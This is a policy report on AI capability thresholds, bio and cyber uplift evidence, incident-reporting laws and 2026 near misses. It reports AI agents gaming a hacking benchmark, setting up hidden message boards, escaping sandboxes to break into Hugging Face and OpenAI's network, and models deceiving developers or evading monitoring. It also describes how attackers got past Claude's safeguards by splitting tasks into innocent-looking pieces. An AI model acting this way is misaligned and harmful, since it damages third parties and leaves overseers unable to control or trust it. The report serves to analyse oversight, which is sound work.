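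The formula above shows how this could work. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. With ten attempts a year and a 20% chance of safeguard failure, Model A may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If the safeguards failed only 2% of the time, the limit would be 0.5 points. The developer then has to find the test score that corresponds to each limit, which gives one threshold for each standard of safeguards.

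A capability threshold set this way can still hide the guesses behind it. If there are really 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the limit is ten times too generous, and nobody who looks only at test scores will notice. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so they don't want to base each release decision directly on one. But a threshold that a developer picks by intuition rests on the same guesses about attackers and safeguards without stating them. Stating them at least lets someone else dispute the figure of ten attempts. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

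### Earlier warnings

A single threshold gives little notice if models approach it quickly. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), propose breaking each dangerous capability into the "precursory capabilities" that come before it, and sorting these into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would report each precursory capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institute would protect the information more tightly as models came closer to the red line, and share it with its counterparts abroad.

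Precursory capabilities for an agent that could survive outside its developer's control might include renting computers, copying its own files and staying unnoticed. Some evaluators already test for these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that models were getting better at self-replication, according to Transformer, an AI news site.

This gives an overseer something to track years before a catastrophe, but it assumes that abilities arrive in roughly the expected order. They may not, because AI models' abilities are uneven. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. An agent might similarly have the four hardest of the five abilities it needs to escape but lack the easiest.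 Its danger would stay low until an update supplied the missing ability, then rise all at once.

### Are the levels good measurements?

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, treats safety levels as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe the risk of catastrophe, so developers infer it from things they can observe, such as test results. Kasirzadeh asks whether the level follows the risk (validity) and whether different evaluators would assign the same level (reliability).

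The essay criticizes Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. That policy defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model", without justifying either figure. It considered one model at a time, although an attacker can combine several models that are each below the threshold. It also left its highest levels undefined. Anthropic later defined more of its levels, so that last criticism is dated, but combinations of models have become more of a concern now that agents work in teams.

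Kasirzadeh also worries about false negatives, in which a developer places a model at too low a level. One proposed remedy is to tie developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications. This would require showing that a classification was wrong. Before a catastrophe, the only way to do so is with another test of the same general kind, and the two tests might share a flaw.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and in August 2026 the company's public report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of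 Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence whether a company is above or below 2.

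Outsiders can't easily settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Faster research is also only a distant proxy for harm, because it could bring dangerous models sooner but could equally speed up work on safeguards.

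### Biology: large gains on paper, small ones in the laboratory

Nobody can yet check whether crossing a biological threshold predicts a catastrophe, but researchers can check the earlier step of whether models that do well on tests help people. Uplift studies compare the results of participants who work with a model and participants who have only the internet.

Amodei wrote in his October 2026 reply to Calvin that Anthropic had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Two trials published in February 2026 give detailed results, though for older models.

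*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

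The trial's main comparison is between four people who finished in one group and five in the other. Numbers that small are compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of finishing, so the trial is much better evidence against an enormous effect than against a smaller but still worrying one.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues studied tasks done at a computer and got a very different result. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that many participants didn't get the most out of them.

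In May 2025, Anthropic reported its own trial of Claude Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. This result was one reason Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the need for its third safety level.

Earlier models had shown little effect even on written tasks. In January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. That month, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

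As AI models became more capable, novices using them got better at planning laboratory work, but by mid-2025 there was no clear increase in what they could complete in the lab. At the end of that year, the UK AI Security Institute reached a more alarming conclusion, that AI was making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices. Both findings could be right if models help more with individual steps than with the whole process. In the laboratory trial, the AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

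Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their biological safeguards between May and July 2025, at about the time of the laboratory trial. On this evidence, they acted early, as a leading indicator is meant to allow. The drawback of acting early is that the safeguards also block some legitimate scientists. But the trial can't justify removing the safeguards in late 2026, because its participants used models that are now well behind the best ones.

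### Cyberattacks: rising scores and real break-ins

Cybersecurity offers a better test, because attacks happen all the time and their victims notice. Developers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on such challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

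Real attacks grew more ambitious in the same months. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm conducting defensive tests.

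Scores and attacks therefore moved in the same direction, but no one can show the same for biology. The thresholds were a poorer guide to timing. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about five months after this campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers used another company's model. Still, OpenAI's definition of High concerns models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an operation from end to end. Professional hackers can do the remaining 10–20% of the work themselves, so serious harm can begin well before full automation.

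In August 2026 OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and the model remained on track for a wide release, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #181*. A month earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August investigation. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, so releasing Astra wouldn't necessarily breach it. An overseer who learns that a model has crossed even the highest threshold therefore still has to ask about the safeguards, which are much harder to test than capabilities.

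The number of real attacks is an imperfect check. It can rise with heavier use or closer monitoring even if the danger hasn't changed, and it can fall because defenders use the same models to repair their systems first. Researchers could separate some of these effects by recording which steps of each attack the model performed and whether the attackers had managed those steps without AI before. These attacks also did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and a model that helps steal data from a few companies may or may not be able to help shut down a power grid.

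### When weakness is the main reason for safety

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic uses more than capability thresholds to argue that the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) is low. Two of its eight claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

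METR's staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

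The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. But that is a short record, and a model that was waiting to cause harm would also have had no major incidents in that time.

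An invented calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,300. Now suppose the next model certainly has the ability, and nothing else has changed. The risk becomes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 1 in 33. It has risen a hundredfold without any incident, any decline in the safeguards or any worsening of the model's intentions. Had the original rating depended on good safeguards instead, a more capable model would have changed it much less.

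Nobody knows exactly when the argument from weakness will stop working, and few tests remain that could show it. METR often measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, which an argument from weakness needs.

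METR still had other reasons, including some information from Anthropic, to think that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. After early tests of the next major version, Claude Mythos 5.2, in September, METR (2026) considered it a substantial advance over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was more uncertain about this than about its judgment of Mythos 5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

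When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause harm, it has to show that the model won't try to or that safeguards will stop it. Both are harder to establish than poor test results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), notes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests.

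In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. An overseer could therefore require developers to state, for each low-risk rating, which of their reasons would fail if the next model were much more capable, and to have replacements ready. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow, which would leave little time to write a new argument after the old one failed.

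### A model that failed on behavior

OpenAI has stopped a release for reasons other than capability. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

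This result contrasts with the August decision about Astra. A model that crossed the top capability threshold for cyberattacks stayed on course for release, while its successor was stopped because of how it behaved. In the formula, capability affects what an attempt could achieve, while deception and straying from authorized tasks affect how often a model makes an attempt and whether its developer notices. An overseer who received only capability reports would not have known why the release was shelved.

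Tests of behavior also have weaknesses as a surrogate for harm. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during that test. OpenAI also chose both the tests and the passing standard, and nobody will learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An overseer would need both models' results on the same tests to tell whether the behavior had improved or the standard had changed.

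## What must AI developers report before anyone is hurt?

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results from an OpenAI executive and a newspaper. An overseer can't count on hearing about every such problem that way, so several governments now require developers to report certain events, though most of these requirements apply only once harm has begun.

The table compares the main ones. Its state rows follow the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which is an unofficial copy of the California law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model.)

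| Rule | What triggers a report | Must harm have occurred? | Testing and internal use | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; a model that deceives its developer | Yes, except for deception | Internal use counts; deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
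| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours after reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Tests in real-world conditions count; most other testing before release doesn't | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authorities |
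| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Not for a cybersecurity breach | No separate rule | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's takes effect the same day.

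The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and in December six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The December deadlines don't cover incident reporting. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule, all three state laws allow developers to follow it instead, provided it is at least as strict and the state approves it. New York would still get a copy of every report.

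### An injury first, then a report

The three states define a reportable incident in almost the same words, so an event that falls outside one law will usually fall outside them all. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and starts using them quietly, and the developer notices the theft the next day. None of the three laws would require the developer to report it unless the developer learned that someone had died or been injured as a result. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the theft, even if nobody had been hurt.

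The state laws also give developers 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that somebody is already dead or injured.

The trigger for catastrophic harm comes later still, after a single incident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A report at that point could help investigators, but the government would probably already know about the disaster.

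Legislators in New York and California considered broader triggers. The original version of New York's act covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm. The amended act repeals that version. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

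The deadlines differ in length and may also start from different events. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on March 1 that a model has been falsifying its logs, and confirm it on March 20. A report would be due in New York and Illinois by March 4. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, so the report there would be due on April 4 if discovery means confirmation.

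All frontier developers have to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a fine if they don't. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million.

### When a model deceives its developer

One trigger in SB 53 needs no injury, and the other two states have copied it. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some invented events show how narrow this is:

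| Event | Reportable if nobody is injured? |
|---|---|
| An agent doing routine coding falsifies the log that its monitoring program reads | Yes, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| An agent leaves its test environment through an open network connection and hides nothing | No, because it deceived nobody |
| A chatbot tricks a customer into revealing a password | No, because the customer isn't the developer |
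| A model hides its reasoning in a test of whether models hide their reasoning | No, because the test was designed to elicit this |
| A model erases its tracks in a test of hacking ability | Unclear, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer |

KQED overlooked this clause when it described SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Still, a state official told Mission Local that July's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

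The clause at least targets the right sort of event. In the earlier invented example, a falsified log could make an agent's escape 1,000 times more dangerous, and an overseer would want to hear about that log even if the agent did no damage. But the law doesn't explain what "materially increased" means or what to compare the risk with, so the developer is the first to decide both.

The number of reports under this clause is also a poor measure of risk, because a developer can report only the deceptions it discovers. If reports fall from ten a year to two, models may have become more honest or better at deceiving people.

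Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months by default. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to one. These summaries could give a state its earliest warning, but they can leave out the most important evidence. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public report.

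### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch. (Francesca Gomez works at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and is not the Gomez who evaluated the oil industry's indicators.) They wrote their own set of eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from other fields:

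1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Do earlier incidents share the same root cause? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)?
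6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

"Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, which is a higher bar than a report to a state agency. An "alert" calls for sharing information or offering help. The researchers applied the criteria to ten real incidents:

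| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese state-sponsored hacking with Claude; mass production of sexualized deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted where AI developers would collect it as training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
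| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting in Gaza; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The Moltbook breach illustrates the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in. The harm was modest, but an attacker with the same access could have done severe damage.

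The ricin case suggests that the criterion for AI's role may be too strict. Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot before anyone was poisoned, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case therefore didn't qualify under the framework, even though a biological or chemical attack is one of the main disasters that AI laws address. Investigators often can't establish what role AI played until long after an arrest, so excluding such cases at the first question would remove them when a warning would be most useful.

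Five escalations out of ten is not a hit rate, because nobody knows whether each incident should have been escalated, and the sample contains no harmless events to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Two of the escalations, for deepfakes and psychological harm, depended on a severity rating of level 4, yet the paper acknowledges that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm on its quantified scale. The researchers treated the combined harm as severe, which is reasonable, but the written scale has no method for combining categories.

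The test is more useful for showing why existing laws don't cover some incidents. The hacking campaign met the new criteria for immediate escalation, but SB 53 would probably not have required a report even if it had been in force. The campaign caused no known death, injury or billion-dollar loss. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but in this case the attackers deceived the model.

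### Four causes of under-detection

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause AI laws to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm for risks that call for action before harm. Gomez and colleagues would escalate early when there is little time to intervene, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can observe both the cause and the result. Theft of model weights meets the last condition especially well, because the developer notices the theft but can't see what the thief does with the weights.

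California's reporting requirement is even narrower than the paper suggests. The definition that governs reporting under SB 53 covers only death and bodily injury. The paper cites a different definition, under which a theft that damages property counts as a critical safety incident. That definition is in the law's whistleblower chapter, where it helps decide which employees are protected.

Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that assessed each one separately could process millions without escalating any.

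Some thresholds are difficult to apply. Before an EU developer can report an infringement of fundamental rights law, someone has to work out which laws count, what infringes them and how an infringement would show up in the developer's data. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are much clearer, but a cyberattack could do real harm to 10,000 people without reaching either.

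Reporting laws are written for harm that comes in separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A problem like this has no start date and no single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would measure the usual rate of a problem and report an abnormal rise.

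Developers could compare the rate of a precursor, such as how often users get past a model's refusals on virology, with its past level and set a tolerance for changes. A similar comparison might have exposed the leak at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But setting a tolerance this way assumes that today's level is acceptable. NASA's engineers also had a tolerance for damaged O-rings, and they kept raising it. Developers also lack standard definitions for many of these problems, so two companies' rates may measure different things.

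### Smallpox, bank outages and pilots' mistakes

Public health has the simplest reporting trigger. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, however mild. For other diseases, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO, so the rules can cover a disease that nobody has seen before.

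This is faster, but the country that reports may lose trade and tourism as a result. An AI developer that reported promptly might similarly lose customers to one that didn't report.

The third criterion in the stress test is an AI version of the smallpox rule, but it would be harder to apply. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, whereas engineers may disagree about whether an agent that opened a blocked web page was out of control. A single smallpox case is also extraordinary because the disease is extinct in the wild, while AI models escape their test environments much more often. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models got out and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An AI list would therefore need narrow entries, such as a model's weights leaving the company or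 an agent running commands on someone else's computers without permission.

EU financial regulation has a rule for related incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major technology failures. Its thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients and more than €100,000 in losses. If a failure recurs within six months from the same apparent cause, the firm has to assess the failures together. For example, if a faulty update knocked out a large bank's payments three times within six months, each time affecting 40,000 clients and costing €40,000, the combined outages would exceed both thresholds even though each one fell below them.

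Adding incidents together works well for widespread, minor harm like the deepfakes, but much less well for near misses if the trigger still depends on harm. An agent could get past the same network filter 12 times in six months without damaging anything, and the total harm would be zero. To catch that pattern, the rule would have to count safeguard failures instead. Someone would also have to recognize that the incidents share a cause, which a developer that treats each escape as a separate bug may never do.

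Aviation relies on the people closest to a mistake to report it. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, following a TWA crash on the approach to Dulles. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident, or the pilot has committed another violation in the past five years.

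Pilots send NASA frank accounts of events that no instrument records, including what the crew misunderstood. They are frank partly because NASA can't punish them, and the FAA, which can, doesn't see who sent the reports. Illinois has done nearly the opposite by requiring AI developers to send their incident reports to the attorney general, who is also the official who would sue them.

Copying the immunity would take some thought, because it works by promising not to suspend a pilot's license. AI engineers have no license to lose and are more likely to worry about being fired or exposing their company to a lawsuit. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations, but that is different from a routine channel for admitting mistakes.

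### Why voluntary reports can't provide a rate

The number of voluntary reports depends on two unknowns:

reports = events × chance that someone reports an event

Suppose an agency receives 200 voluntary reports of AI agents escaping in one year and 300 in the next. If people reported 20% of escapes in the first year and 40% in the second, the true number fell from 1,000 to 750 while reports rose by half. Dividing by agent-hours wouldn't help, because the agency still wouldn't know how many escapes occurred. Voluntary reports can show that a kind of event happens and set a minimum for how many occurred, but they can't show whether it is becoming more common.

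A legal duty makes developers more likely to report but doesn't guarantee that they will, so an overseer would still want a second source. Suppose developers report 60 escapes, outside companies report 40 that they noticed themselves, and 24 appear on both lists. The developers reported 24 of the outside companies' 40, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all escapes, the true total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to notice the same obvious escapes, and it can't cover events that outsiders couldn't have observed.

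The state laws already let the public report critical safety incidents, and those reports could supply part of a second list. Agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, with the audit reports going to the same two state offices. The audits check compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, not the rules on incident reports, but they may still help because a framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents.

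### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

The main argument for a duty to report is that developers have most of the evidence and the least reason to share it. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most kinds of AI incident, only the developer can see the hazard, and the people who could judge the harm don't know that anything has happened. Without a duty to report, the public hears about a near miss mainly when the developer volunteers it or an outsider notices. KQED observes that nobody in government can tell how often models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

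One objection to a broad reporting duty is that the agency would receive more trivial reports than it could handle. That depends on what triggers a report. If AI agents carried out a billion tasks a year and took an unauthorized action in one of every 100,000, reporting each of those tasks would produce 10,000 reports, which about six full-time staff could read at an hour each. If the rate were one in 1,000, the agency would need about 600 people. Nuclear regulators can keep up because plants file few event reports, only 165 in 2024.

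The usual reply is that developers could report a short list of serious events within days and send periodic totals for the rest, together with the number of agent-hours. The totals would be quick to read, but an agency that received only totals could easily miss the one unauthorized command that nearly caused a disaster. It would therefore also need the right to examine individual cases.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, and the reports create a security risk. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards can show others how to do it, and an agency that collects hundreds of these accounts becomes an attractive target for hackers. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and their annual summaries will contain only anonymized, combined information. Anonymizing and combining the reports may not hide much when only a handful of companies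 build frontier models. A better protection is to leave the working details out of the first report and let cleared officials inspect them at the company.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer. A company that writes "our agent deceived us and reached a customer's network" has produced evidence for anyone who later sues it. The states' exemptions keep reports from journalists and competitors, but the reporting sections of the laws don't prevent the reports from being used in court. Legislators could add such a protection, at least for near misses reported on time, but then someone harmed in a later incident might be unable to use the company's own warning to prove that it knew of the danger. As a compromise, legislators could protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a court could still see the logs.

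These objections don't justify waiting for an injury before requiring developers to report stolen weights or an agent breaking into another company's computers. Such events should be rare enough for an agency to read about each one, and serious enough that the government might need to act the same day. The objections are stronger against a duty to report every unauthorized command, since a periodic count would give the agency most of the information it needs.

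California may soon broaden its rules. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and giving it the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has said the state's rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, August 2026). For the reporting rules, legislators could start from New York's original wording, which required evidence of increased risk instead of an injury.

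## What did the AI near misses of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. By the end of November, the public had learned of several other cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had done things nobody asked them to do. None of these cases is known to have injured anyone. They show who notices such events, who hears about them and how long that takes.

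### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer), and switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

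OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied them with software, and on July 8 one agent's request for help grew into a message board. They also used this system to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

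The agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, reached a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned to OpenAI's own research network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to part of it.

The agents did all this to get a better test score, and it couldn't have worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the right answers, which they had obtained by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

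Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that an AI agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on July 21. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

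This was a harm event for Hugging Face under Wei and Heim's definitions, and it was a near miss only relative to a much worse outcome.

### Six weeks of earlier signs

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behavior before. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software system: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. OpenAI then had at least three chances to act:

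- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled the later incidents were unaware of the board or didn't see its significance.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator access to the system the day before.
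- **July 4–5:** The agents' heavy use crashed the system. Staff found the break-in, removed the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the system, which also erased the message board.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by July 8. The July repairs fixed the software but did not change the models. The model behind most of the attack had gone through training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

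The late-May observation resembles Bert Dunn's memo about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, because the people who saw the problem weren't the ones who could act on it. The response on June 27 is harder to excuse, because the staff had the main facts and pausing a test has few downsides.

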